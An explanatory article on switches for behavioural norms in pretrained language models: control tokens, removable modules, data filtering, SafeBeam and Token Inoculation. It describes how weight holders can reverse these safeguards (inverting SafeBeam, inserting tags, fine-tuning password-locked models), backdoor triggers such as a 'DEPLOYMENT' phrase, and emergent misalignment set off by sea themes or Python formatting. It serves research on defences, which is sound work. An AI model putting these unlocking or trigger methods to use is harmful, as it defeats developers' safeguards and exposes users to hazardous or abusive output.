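# Who controls adjustable norms in pretrained language models: control tokens, removable modules and filtering

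## What does it mean for a pretrained norm to have a switch?

A norm is a standard of behavior that a developer trains a language model to follow, such as refusing certain requests or avoiding abusive language. Developers usually add norms late in training, once the model can read and write, but they can also build them in during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Changing a norm built in that early can mean repeating an expensive training run, unless the developer has also built in a switch. A switch is a feature of the model that changes which norm it follows, or which knowledge it shows, without retraining. It may be a special symbol in the model's input or a block of the network that the developer can disable. A switch raises a question of control because anyone with access to it can use it.

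### Tokens, weights and the stages of training

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A developer can add tokens that act as markers and don't stand for any word. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, based on the tokens so far. It generates text by picking one, appending it and repeating the process.

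Those probabilities depend on the model's weights (roughly synonymous with parameters), the numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network influences the next. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), an early study of switchable norms, used models with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of filtered training data, used models with 6.9 billion.

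Pretraining sets the weights. They start out random, and the training procedure adjusts them over a huge body of text so that each token that actually came next becomes more probable. For a document x made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the standard objective is to maximize

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

That sum counts courteous sentences and insults in the same way. Internet text contains many insults, so a model that predicts both well scores better than one that predicts only courteous sentences. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

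Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but hasn't been taught how to treat a user. Post-training teaches it this. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, in which the developer continues to adjust the weights using a far smaller set of chosen material. The model may learn by imitating example answers, or from a score that rises for good outputs and falls for bad ones. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also fine-tune the model, and much of the dispute about switches depends on that fact.

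### Who can reach the weights

A company that sells access to a model usually keeps the weights on its own machines. Customers send text through a web page or an application programming interface (API) and get text back. The company can screen inputs and outputs, and it can quickly replace the model for every customer. Developers of leading closed models often combine safety training with content classifiers and enforcement of use policies, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

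An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for download. Bengio and colleagues stress that such a release is irreversible. Hosting sites can take a model down, but copies persist elsewhere, and a developer who finds a flaw cannot make other people install the fix. Open release also has benefits. A small team can adapt a model to a minority language that no large company serves, and an organization with sensitive records can run the model without sending them to anyone. Open-weight models are also capable enough for their behavior to matter. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, puts the usual lag at several months.

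Four parties can have a hand in changing a norm:

- The developer trains the model.
- A deployer offers it to the public, either through the developer's service or on its own machines.
- A user types into whatever the deployer has built.
- A weight holder has a copy of the parameters, and can feed the model any input, delete any part of it or fine-tune it.

These roles overlap. The developer is always a weight holder, and a deployer who downloads an open-weight model becomes one. Someone who steals the weights does too, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025. A deployer who uses a model through an API can change only what the developer exposes. That access can be substantial, since some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them the weights. The user of a closed service has the least control and can usually change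 only the wording of a request.

### Norms and hazardous knowledge

A well-behaved model declines to write a vicious insult about a colleague or to give advice on making a pathogen spread more easily. Almost any model that writes fluent English can compose the insult, so declining is entirely a matter of disposition. With the pathogen, it also matters whether the model has accurate information to give. Hazardous knowledge is information a model could supply that helps someone do serious harm, and whether the model is willing to supply it is a norm.

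*Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from EleutherAI, the research group that led the filtering study, illustrates the difference with the example of bomb-making. A model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help with making one, even if it never refuses.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise knowledge and propensities also respond differently to changes in the training data. Precise scientific facts come from a small subset of documents, so removing those documents can remove the facts. A propensity, such as toxicity or a readiness to go along with harmful requests, doesn't require precise knowledge, so it may survive the removal. This speculation would explain why they succeeded in filtering biology texts while other groups had poorer results filtering toxic and generally harmful text.

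The hypothesis seems plausible, but even if it is wrong, the distinction matters for reading the evidence. Public argument about switches is often about norms, such as what a model should be willing to say, and about who gets to decide them. Most experiments on filtering and removable modules measure knowledge instead, so a result about virology papers does not carry over to rudeness without further argument.

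### The two tests that recur

The knowledge experiments rely on two multiple-choice exams. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published the first, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Specialists wrote its questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions, but the released set that later researchers use has 3,668. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget, lists 1,273 of these on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

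The exam is called a "proxy" because its questions cover precursors to the dangerous material, components of it and closely related topics. A public exam on actual weapon-making would itself be a hazard. One biology question asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Gene therapists ordinarily know this, but Li and colleagues judge that wide access to such knowledge could do harm.

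They also take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score doesn't necessarily mean the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

A model can score low on a test because it lacks the knowledge or because its knowledge has been suppressed. Researchers tell the two apart by fine-tuning the model on relevant text and testing it again. A model's tamper resistance is the amount of further training that someone who has the weights needs to restore what the developer removed or suppressed.

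Another weakness of the exam, which O'Brien and colleagues found, is that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They stopped training their own models at around 50%, so a rule that requires no knowledge of biology closes most of the gap between guessing and their unfiltered baseline. To address this, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second version, with 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

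The second exam is older and broader. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (MMLU), collected 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question again has four options, so the chance score is 25%. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it rates most probable as the next token. GPT-3, the strongest model they tried without special fine-tuning, scored 43.9% with a few worked examples in its input, and they estimated expert performance at about 89.8%. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now score over 90%, so MMLU is of little use for ranking them.

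Researchers who remove knowledge from models use MMLU as the control. A developer who takes out hazardous virology wants the WMDP score to fall toward 25% and the MMLU score to stay where it was. If both fall, the procedure has simply damaged the model. The two exams partly overlap, so O'Brien and colleagues set aside four biological MMLU subjects and report the other 53 separately.

Neither exam measures a norm. A model could know every answer on WMDP and still refuse to give them to the public, or fail WMDP and still use foul language. To test a norm, researchers have to look at what a model writes. Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples of text from each of their models and used an automatic classifier to estimate how likely each sample was to be toxic, a label that covers insults, profanities and threats.

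### Four ways to build in a rule against abusive language

A rule against abusive language is a convenient running example because that toxicity trial covered three of the four designs a developer might choose.

In the most familiar design, the developer pretrains a model on ordinary web text, including abuse, and then fine-tunes it to be civil. The finished model keeps its full ability to be abusive but has learned a habit of not using it. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues, who called this sort of habit a "wrapper" around capabilities that fine-tuning rarely alters. On that account, a little more fine-tuning brings the old behavior back. This design has no switch in the strict sense, because changing the rule takes more training, though perhaps not much.

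Conditional training moves the rule into pretraining without discarding any text. A classifier scores each sentence of the training data, and the developer puts one control token before sentences that pass a threshold and another before those that fail. The model learns what kind of writing follows each token, so the trained model can produce either kind. In use, the developer's software begins the text with the token for acceptable sentences. In the trial by Korbak and colleagues, this lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

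A removable module gives unwanted material its own set of weights. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add small extra blocks beside the main block in each layer of the network, one for each category of text they want to control. A training batch from one of those categories always updates that category's module, but updates the shared weights only some of the time. Turning the module off afterwards should then disable what the model learned from that category. Their trials used topics of children's stories, three scientific and technical fields, and a programming language, so a module for abusive language is an extrapolation from their work. The weights would contain the abuse until the developer physically deleted the module (excision), and the shared network would still contain any traces that had leaked into it during training.

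Filtering leaves no second behavior for anyone to switch on. In the version that Korbak and colleagues tested, the developer discards every document whose average score falls below a threshold and pretrains on the rest. The model learns nothing from the discarded documents, but it still learns from any abuse that the classifier missed, and it could still assemble an insult from ordinary words.

### Revisable by whom?

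Suppose that a year after training, the developer learns that its classifier marked one community's harmless slang as abusive. This worry is realistic. Korbak and colleagues cite evidence that filtering can amplify existing social biases, which is one of their reasons for keeping the unwanted text in the training data.

A developer who used a removable module can turn it back on, and one who used control tokens can have their software insert the other token. Both remedies are crude because a two-position switch brings back the real abuse along with the slang. But the model has already learned the material, so a short round of fine-tuning might separate the slang from the abuse. A developer who filtered the training data has to find the missing text and train the model on it.

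A stranger who has the complete weights, including the module, and wants the model to produce abuse can follow the same steps as the developer. This takes about the same effort, because an operation on the weights has the same effect whoever performs it. The same property of the model therefore lets the developer revise the norm and lets the stranger reverse it.

One ability can exist without the other only when the developer has something that the stranger lacks. In a closed service, that is the weights. In an open-weight release, it could be the module or the training data. Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could remove the modules for dual-use capabilities, those with both beneficial and harmful applications, before distributing a model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data for retraining a filtered model on dangerous biology might cost tens of thousands of dollars and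 take a lot of expert time to assemble. That obstacle is much weaker for the running example, because a stranger can collect insults from the internet for free.

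## How do control tokens work, and what do they leave in the weights?

A control token is an extra entry in a model's vocabulary. Like any token, it has an embedding, a list of numbers that the network takes as input whenever the token appears. In Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, that list has only 5,120 numbers. Most of what the model learns about the token is stored elsewhere, in the weights it uses for all text, because the same network has to write differently depending on whether the token is present. The model keeps what it learned from the text that the token marked in training, and the danger of switching the token on or off depends mostly on what that text was.

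### Conditional training, step by step

Researchers were steering models with special tokens well before the toxicity trial, usually by putting a token at the head of a whole document. Korbak and colleagues found that the method worked much better when they labelled every sentence, and they did this throughout pretraining. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Split each training document into segments, which are sentences in prose and lines in computer code.
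2. Score each segment with an automatic tool, such as the toxicity classifier.
3. Label each segment with a "good" or "bad" token, depending on the threshold. Leave a random 1% of segments unlabelled, so that the model also sees plain text.
4. Pretrain on all of it with the standard objective.
5. To generate text, start with the good token and set the probability of the bad token to zero at every step.

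Suppose a forum post has three sentences, and the classifier gives them toxicity probabilities of 0.0002, 0.4 and 0.0004. The threshold in the toxicity trial was about 0.00056, so the labels are good, bad and good. If sᵢ stands for a segment and cᵢ for the control token in front of it, the training objective for the post is to maximize

log p(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, c₃, s₃) = log p(c₁) + log p(s₁ | c₁) + log p(c₂ | c₁, s₁) + log p(s₂ | c₁, s₁, c₂) + …

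This is ordinary pretraining on a slightly longer text. The model learns to predict both the text that follows each control token and the control token itself, through terms such as p(c₂ | c₁, s₁). After a heated exchange, the model may give the bad token a high probability, and if the software let it write that token, it would continue in the bad mode. Step 5 includes a block to prevent this. For prose, Korbak and colleagues blocked both tokens once the text had started. For code, they let the model write the good token before each new line and deleted those tokens afterwards.

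A standard model samples from p(text), while a conditionally trained one samples from p(text | c₁ = good). The conditionally trained model's weights also encode p(text | c₁ = bad).

### What the trial found

Korbak and colleagues tried the method on three tasks: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information, and writing Python code that follows PEP 8, the language's style guide. To find personal information, they used a detector that searched for items such as email addresses, phone numbers and people's names. They trained every model on 3.32 billion tokens.

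They compared standard pretraining with five ways of using the scores:

- Conditional training labels the segments, as above.
- Filtering drops the low-scoring documents.
- Unlikelihood training treats good segments normally and pushes down the probability of each token in bad ones.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies a segment's contribution to the objective by exp(R/β), where R is its score and β is a constant, so better segments count for more.
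- Advantage-weighted regression works similarly, but first subtracts the model's own estimate of the score from R.

Of the five methods, only conditional training leaves a control token that can switch the model's behavior after training. It also gave the best overall results. Korbak and colleagues measured general ability by estimating how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Conditional training was the only method that no other method beat on both cleanliness and closeness to GPT-3 in any of the three tasks.

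Filtering produced the cleanest Python and ranked first or second for cleanliness on every task. On personal information and code, however, it moved the model further from GPT-3 than any other method did. That penalty may not apply to lighter filters, because this one kept only the best-scoring quarter of documents and the model went through them about four times. Measuring closeness to GPT-3 also favors models trained the way GPT-3 was, as Korbak and colleagues point out. When the model had a hundred attempts at each programming problem, filtering matched standard pretraining at generating programs that ran correctly, but conditional training did not.

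The evidence is clearer that conditional training works better from the start than as a later correction. Korbak and colleagues took standard models that were half or nine-tenths of the way through pretraining and switched them to conditional training for the remaining tokens. On personal information, conditional training from the start reached an average score of 0.0013, where lower is better. Starting halfway gave 0.0018, and starting for the last tenth gave 0.0023. Even a tenth of pretraining is far more training than developers normally do in fine-tuning, so normal fine-tuning would probably do worse still.

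They also simulated an attacker by having another language model write prompts designed to draw out bad behavior, building on the most successful prompts over ten rounds. The most effective prompts drew output with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the standard model and 0.16 from the conditionally trained one. But the attacker was still improving against every method after ten rounds, so the good token makes bad output rarer but doesn't rule it out.

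In these attacks, the operator's software put the good token before the attacker's prompt and blocked the bad token in the reply. The trial therefore covers only operators who want the good mode and attackers who can write the prompt but not choose the token.

Google also used control tokens in PaLM 2, a large model released in 2023. Korbak and colleagues note that Google got good results on toxicity with the tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data.

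### How bad is the bad mode?

In the toxicity trial, the threshold was so strict that only about the safest 5% of sentences were marked with the good token. The other 95% were marked with the bad token, though most were civil. So despite the token's name, a model in bad mode was far from writing only abuse.

Bayes' rule shows what follows. For any sentence s,

p(s | bad) = p(s) × p(bad | s) / p(bad)

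The middle factor cannot exceed 1, and p(bad) is about 0.95. So if a model reproduced the proportions of its training data exactly, its bad mode would write any given sentence at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as often as a standard model. The standard model's average toxicity score is 0.0141, so the bad mode's would be at most about 0.0148. A real model could exceed this limit, particularly after a long run of bad tokens, and the team saw toxic text when they tried the bad mode informally. Still, someone who has the weights and turns on bad mode should mostly get an ordinary web-trained model.

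By the same formula, the bad mode is much worse when the bad token is rare. If a developer labelled only the worst 1% of sentences as bad, the bad mode could produce those sentences a hundred times as often as a standard model. The threshold the developer chooses therefore determines how concentrated the bad mode is, as well as how clean the default is.

For personal information, Korbak and colleagues used a different threshold, labeling a sentence bad if the detector found even one item in it. The bad token therefore preceded only sentences with details such as names, addresses or numbers. If a tenth of all sentences contained such an item (an invented figure), a model in bad mode would produce them at about ten times the normal rate. Since language models sometimes repeat their training data word for word, it would be easier to extract private details from a model in that mode than from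 a standard model. Both switches came from the same method and study, but flipping the one for personal information is likely to be more harmful relative to a model that never had a switch.

### A tag that works as a detector

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens, and changed the token's purpose. They use only a harmfulness tag, which never appears in safe passages, and have no counterpart for good text. When a classifier flags a passage as unsafe, they insert the tag at random positions amounting to 5% of the passage's length.

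At generation time, the software checks how likely the model is to produce the tag, rather than putting the tag in the model's input. The method, which Maini and colleagues call SafeBeam, modifies beam search, a standard procedure that keeps several partial texts going at once and extends each of them token by token. For every extended text, SafeBeam looks up the probability that the next token would be the tag. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest probabilities and continues with the most fluent of the rest. The search therefore tends to abandon replies that are heading towards something that resembles flagged text.

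The tag was only one of several changes, so its effect has to be separated from theirs. Maini and colleagues also rewrote mildly harmful web pages to explain the harm, turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses, and generated articles of moral education from those dialogues. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests a model complies with. They first gave the models ordinary safety fine-tuning, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which were unrelated to safety but undid some of the earlier training.

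| Pretraining | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 23.0% |
| All of these, with the tag and SafeBeam | 8.3% |

The changes to the data account for 15.8 percentage points of the improvement over unaltered text, and the tag together with SafeBeam accounts for another 14.7. About half of the improvement therefore depends on special software during generation. The pattern was similar in the base models, before any fine-tuning, where the attack success rate fell from 44.1% to 28.8% with the data changes and to 11.6% with SafeBeam.

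Maini and colleagues also tried introducing the tag only at fine-tuning. The attack success rate after the mathematics training was then around 30%, against about 8% when the tag was present during pretraining. This gap probably overstates the benefit of including the tag in pretraining, because the comparison model had standard pretraining and so apparently lacked the rewritten pages and refusals too.

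Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested timing more directly. Using the same recipe and model size, they introduced the interventions at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never, and trained on safe text alone until then. With ordinary sampling, models did best when the interventions began after 20% or 60%. When models generated text with SafeBeam, they generally did best with the tags present from the start, although a later start held up better against an attack that appends an optimized string of characters to the request.

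Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam needs a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, and that longer exposure strengthens this link. They found some support for this when they trained a linear classifier to tell safe from unsafe passages using only the model's internal activations. The classifier did best on models trained with the tags from the start, so early tagging evidently leaves a clear internal distinction between the two kinds of text. Sam and colleagues acknowledge a confound, which is that an earlier start also means more safety data in total. But more data did not consistently produce safer models, so quantity alone cannot explain the results.

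Neither paper gives much attention to users who want the harmful text. SafeBeam protects users only if the party running the model chooses to use it. Anyone who holds the weights can sample normally instead, or reverse the rule and keep the candidates with the highest tag probabilities, so that the detector guides the search towards harm. They could also insert the tag in the input. Because the tag accompanied only flagged passages in training, it should trigger a more concentrated harmful mode than the bad token did in the toxicity trial.

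This possibility matters more for models that anyone can download, and Maini and colleagues describe their code, data and weights as open source. The main releases, the SafeLM family, do not seem to contain the tag. They are on the model-hosting site Hugging Face under the name of Locus Lab, a Carnegie Mellon research group. The card for the base model, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B*, mentions scoring, rephrasing and refusal training, and the checkpoint's name adds moral education. The card for the fine-tuned version, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, gives the same list. Neither card mentions a tag or SafeBeam. If the cards are complete, someone who downloads SafeLM gets the model with the 23.0% attack success rate, and the 8.3% figure doesn't apply.

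Tagged versions also seem to be available. The wider listing from locuslab, *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining*, includes experimental checkpoints with "metadata" in their names, sometimes followed by "5p", which fits the 5% insertion rate. These file names are only indirect evidence.

### Hazardous answers behind a token

*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) deliberately puts hazardous material behind a token. The method, Token Inoculation, is meant for fields such as virology, where dangerous and useful knowledge overlap. A model that learns only to refuse dangerous questions there tends to refuse harmless ones too. Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more accurately if it also learns the answers it has to withhold.

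They applied the method to five existing open-weight models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. All five had already been post-trained, so this is continued pretraining, and nobody yet knows how the method would perform if used from the start of pretraining. The method has two stages.

The first uses 5,000 biology documents from a collection that accompanies the WMDP exam, mixed with 10,000 general ones. A scorer compares each sentence with terms from laboratory manipulation, such as "plasmid", and clinical medicine, such as "patient". The sentences closest to the laboratory end of this scale, about 40% of the biology text, get the inoculation token in front of them.

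In the second stage, the model is trained on 2,000 hazardous multiple-choice questions with the token directly before the answer. It is also trained on 500 of the same questions without the token, each followed by a refusal. About 7,000 ordinary examples help preserve its general skills.

Lee and colleagues exclude the control token from the training objective, so the model never learns to write it. Korbak and colleagues had to block the bad token to stop their model from writing it. Lee and colleagues' method would not work for SafeBeam, which depends on the model having learned to predict the tag.

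On the WMDP biology questions, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong answers. Across all five models, the resulting accuracy ranged from 17.4% to 30.2%. The 14-billion-parameter model's average on selected MMLU subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training it on refusals alone lowered its WMDP accuracy further, to 1.9%, but reduced its MMLU average to 47.9% because it also refused many harmless questions.

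Using the token in the first stage helped lower WMDP accuracy. When Lee and colleagues left the biology text unlabelled and used the token only in fine-tuning, accuracy fell no lower than 36.9%.

They also tested their claim that knowing the answers makes refusals more precise, by varying the proportion of correct answers in the token's mode from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge in that mode were better at refusing dangerous questions while still answering harmless ones, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. This suggests that a developer who filled the token's mode with wrong answers to make it harmless would also make the default mode's refusals less precise.

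In the toxicity trial, the bad token stood in front of almost the whole web, so it wasn't specific to abuse. The inoculation token, by contrast, stands directly in front of answers to hazardous questions, and the model gives such answers when the token is present. With the token, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 80.4% on WMDP biology and refused nothing. The original model scored 79.2%, so on this exam the token gives access to existing knowledge without adding to it.

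A developer choosing a switch therefore can't assign the same level of risk to all control tokens. A bad mode that resembles an ordinary base model gives an attacker little they couldn't get from another base model, but one that reliably answers hazardous questions is much more useful to them, especially if the model can provide more information than those already available for download.

### What a user can reach and what a weight holder can reach

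Lee and colleagues assume that the provider of a closed service holds the token and controls the software and the tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens. The attacker sees only the model's output and its probabilities. Their threat model excludes attackers who have the weights, and they say that an open-weight release would need additional defenses that act on the weights.

Within a closed service, an obvious attack is to type the token into a question. Lee and colleagues tried this on the 14-billion-parameter model, in the chat format that a public service would use:

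| How the token reaches the model | WMDP biology: correct | WMDP biology: refused | MMLU virology: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's software puts it at the start of the reply | 80.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| It doesn't | 10.1% | 86.3% | 25.3% |
| User types it, and the tokenizer recognizes it | 8.2% | 88.8% | 38.0% |
| User types it, and the tokenizer splits it into ordinary pieces | 2.3% | 97.3% | 77.7% |

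When a user types the token, the model becomes slightly more likely to refuse. The token's effect seems to depend on its position. In training, it always came directly before the answer. In the chat format, that position is in the model's reply, where only the provider's software can write, and the user's text comes earlier. If the provider also leaves the token out of the public tokenizer, the typed version splits into five meaningless fragments and the model refuses even more often.

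As a side effect, the typed token makes the model refuse more harmless questions. Llama 3.1-8B, a smaller open-weight model, refused 99.2% of general-knowledge questions when the token appeared in the user's text. An attacker who could insert the token into someone else's prompt might disable the service for them. The experiment tested only one fixed way of inserting the token and, unlike the ten-round attack in the toxicity trial, did not search for wording that works better.

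A user can influence a model's mode without typing any special token. *Steerable by Design* (2026), a November paper that builds on conditional training, explains how with a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. If f is the source of a text, the model's prediction for the next token is a weighted average over the possible sources:

p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(next token | text so far, f) × p(f | text so far)

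The sum runs over the values of f. The last factor is the weight the model gives to each source, and it depends on the text so far, which the user can write. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can shift the weight towards Reddit, and the model will continue in that style. If the operator supplies f directly, that factor drops out and the user's style no longer determines the source.

*Steerable by Design* extends this from two labels to a large set of features. They come from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many components, each ideally corresponding to one recognizable concept. The features enter the model through their own encoder, separate from the text. The main network can use the encoder's output, but a user's text can't directly change that output. In normal use the model predicts the features from the text so far, so a user's wording presumably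 still indirectly affects any feature the operator doesn't set.

These arrangements all depend on a boundary between the user's text and the operator's software, but anyone who holds the weights controls both. They can put the inoculation token at the start of the reply, where the provider would, or feed the separate encoder any features they like. Removing the token from the released files might make this harder, but the shared weights would still contain the behavior associated with it.

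Later safety training does not necessarily remove the capability that a control token unlocks. Lee and colleagues took a version of their model that answers in full sentences and gave it an extra round of refusal training, using prompts designed to get around its safeguards. It then scored 1.3% on the WMDP biology questions without the token and 43.6% with it, about the same as the original model's 42.7% in this format. A model trained only to refuse went through the same extra round and scored just 0.5% with the token.

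## Can the switch be deleted or locked before release?

In a discussion of the toxicity trial on the web forum LessWrong, a reader proposed that developers delete the bad token from the tokenizer and the model's parameters just before releasing a model publicly. Anyone who wanted the bad mode would first have to rediscover the token's embedding. Korbak, the trial's lead author, replied that the developer could even block the direction in the model's activations corresponding to that embedding. Neither offered an experiment, but other researchers have tested some of the assumptions behind the idea.

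### What deletion removes

The models in the trial represent each token with 768 numbers, so deleting the bad token's embedding would remove about 0.0006% of the parameters and require no retraining. The developer's software already keeps the model from writing the bad token, so the good mode should work as before. Nobody could turn on the bad mode by typing the token. The developer could keep a private copy of the embedding and restore the switch later, but outsiders would find it harder to restore.

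An outsider who tries to guess a substitute may well fail, because a close match to the trigger isn't always enough. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search for hidden triggers in several models. One model repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt opens with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The search found a cluster of phrases about deployment, but none of them triggered the behavior. Another model drops its safeguards when a request sits between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. For that model, the search suggested role-play as an archaic character, which didn't work as a trigger either.

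Deleting the embedding removes only a label, and the behavior the label selects remains in the weights. With the toxicity models, someone who has the weights may not need a substitute for the label. If the input contains no control token, the model should predict roughly a weighted average of the two modes, just as the model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit averages over its two sources.

About 95% of the training sentences carried the bad token, so for typical text the model's output without any control token should be close to the bad mode. Anyone with the model's weights can get this output by leaving out the good token, even if the bad token has been deleted. The match could be poor, because the model saw only 1% of its training segments without a control token, but deleting the bad token doesn't make it worse.

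Deleting the switch would be more effective with Lee and colleagues' inoculation token. Their model refuses hazardous questions when the token is missing, so someone with the weights would have to find another way to get the answers.

### Blocking a direction

Korbak's addition is meant to go further than removing one entry from a table. At each layer, a network represents its input as lists of numbers, called activations. Let h be one of these lists, and let u be a list of length one that points in the same direction as the bad token's embedding. Blocking that direction means replacing h with

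h′ = h − (h · u)u

The product h · u measures how much of the embedding's direction h contains, and the subtraction removes exactly that much. Unlike deletion, subtraction would also weaken any substitute embedding that pointed in roughly the same direction.

This works only if the signal stays in that direction as it passes through the network. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces such a signal through Gaperon-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. During pretraining, the model's developers planted a harmless trigger of three Latin words (nine tokens) that makes the model switch from English to French.

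Early layers gather the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last position in the text, where the model predicts the next token. In many of the middle layers, classifiers trained to recognize French detect only English at that position. The signal is still present, because the switch fails if the researchers corrupt that position at any layer. The last layer then turns the signal into French. A defense that looked for French in the middle layers would miss the signal.

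Kulumba and colleagues looked for the direction of ordinary French text, so they did not test Korbak's version, which would block the direction of the trigger's own embedding. They also found that the French direction is poorly defined in many of the middle layers. Still, their results give developers reason to doubt that a signal will stay where it started. The only method that reliably stopped it, corrupting the last position, also harmed the model's other abilities.

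A trigger can also keep working after its visible traces are erased. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified early-layer weights where fine-tuning had left signs of a planted trigger phrase. Khilar reset all of those weights to their original values, but the trigger still worked on 97% of prompts.

Anyone who has the weights can also undo a block. They can remove a software block by deleting a line of code. If the block is built into the weights, more training may create another route to the same behavior.

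### Recovering a behavior without its trigger

The closest experiment to the deletion proposal is in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues fine-tuned models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. They did not delete the password, but doing so beforehand would not have hindered them, so their results are a fair guide to what deletion can achieve.

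Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code and solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU required a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Training on one subject often restored performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

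Greenblatt and colleagues also tested whether an outsider who has no good examples, but can tell right answers from wrong ones, could unlock the model by rewarding correct answers. This often worked, though less reliably. It did poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model hardly ever produced a correct answer to reward.

These models learned their passwords in fine-tuning, and a switch built in during pretraining might be harder to get around. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models (18 million parameters) from scratch on a toy task, applying simple functions to short lists of numbers. Without the password, half of the 32 functions did nothing. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning, but still only a small number. The researchers compare this setup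 to the conditional training of Korbak and colleagues.

That comparison is limited because the toy models are thousands of times smaller than current ones, and because the experiments hid skills, whereas the toxicity trial tested a norm. During locking, the larger models also learned to imitate a model specially trained for the task whenever the password was present, which may have made the hidden skill unusually easy to recover. Still, the factor of two to four is the best available estimate of how much early training adds to such a lock, and it would only briefly delay a determined person who has the weights.

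### Switches thrown by accident

An ordinary user might also trigger the bad mode by accident, because a model can learn to associate bad behavior with any feature that its bad training examples share.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this using emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations. Developers can counter the effect by mixing harmless examples into the training data. Models trained on the mixture pass standard tests but may still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad examples.

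In one experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of them were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. They asked the model general questions, and then versions of the same questions with a fish or sea theme. They highlight three of the eight pairs:

| Subject of the question | Misaligned answers, ordinary version | Misaligned answers, sea version |
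|---|---|---|
| Being bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| Making a quick buck | 0% | 4.3% |
| Historical figures for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |

None of these questions is a request for a recipe. The model had learned to behave worse in general when the subject was the sea, so a developer who tested it only with ordinary questions would have found nothing wrong.

The format of a request can have the same effect. When insecure code made up 20% of its training mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when instructed to answer with a Python string, and less than 0.4% of the time without that instruction. In a related experiment, a model trained only on insecure code was then trained on 10,000 harmless conversations. Its rate with the Python instructions fell sharply, to 0.41%, but was still about ten times the rate without them.

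Inoculation prompting is even closer to a control token. The developer puts an instruction in front of the bad examples during training, so that the behavior becomes tied to the instruction, and then removes the instruction when the model is in use. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that teaches a model to take on Hitler's identity when a question asks for a particular answer format. Their instruction told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing.

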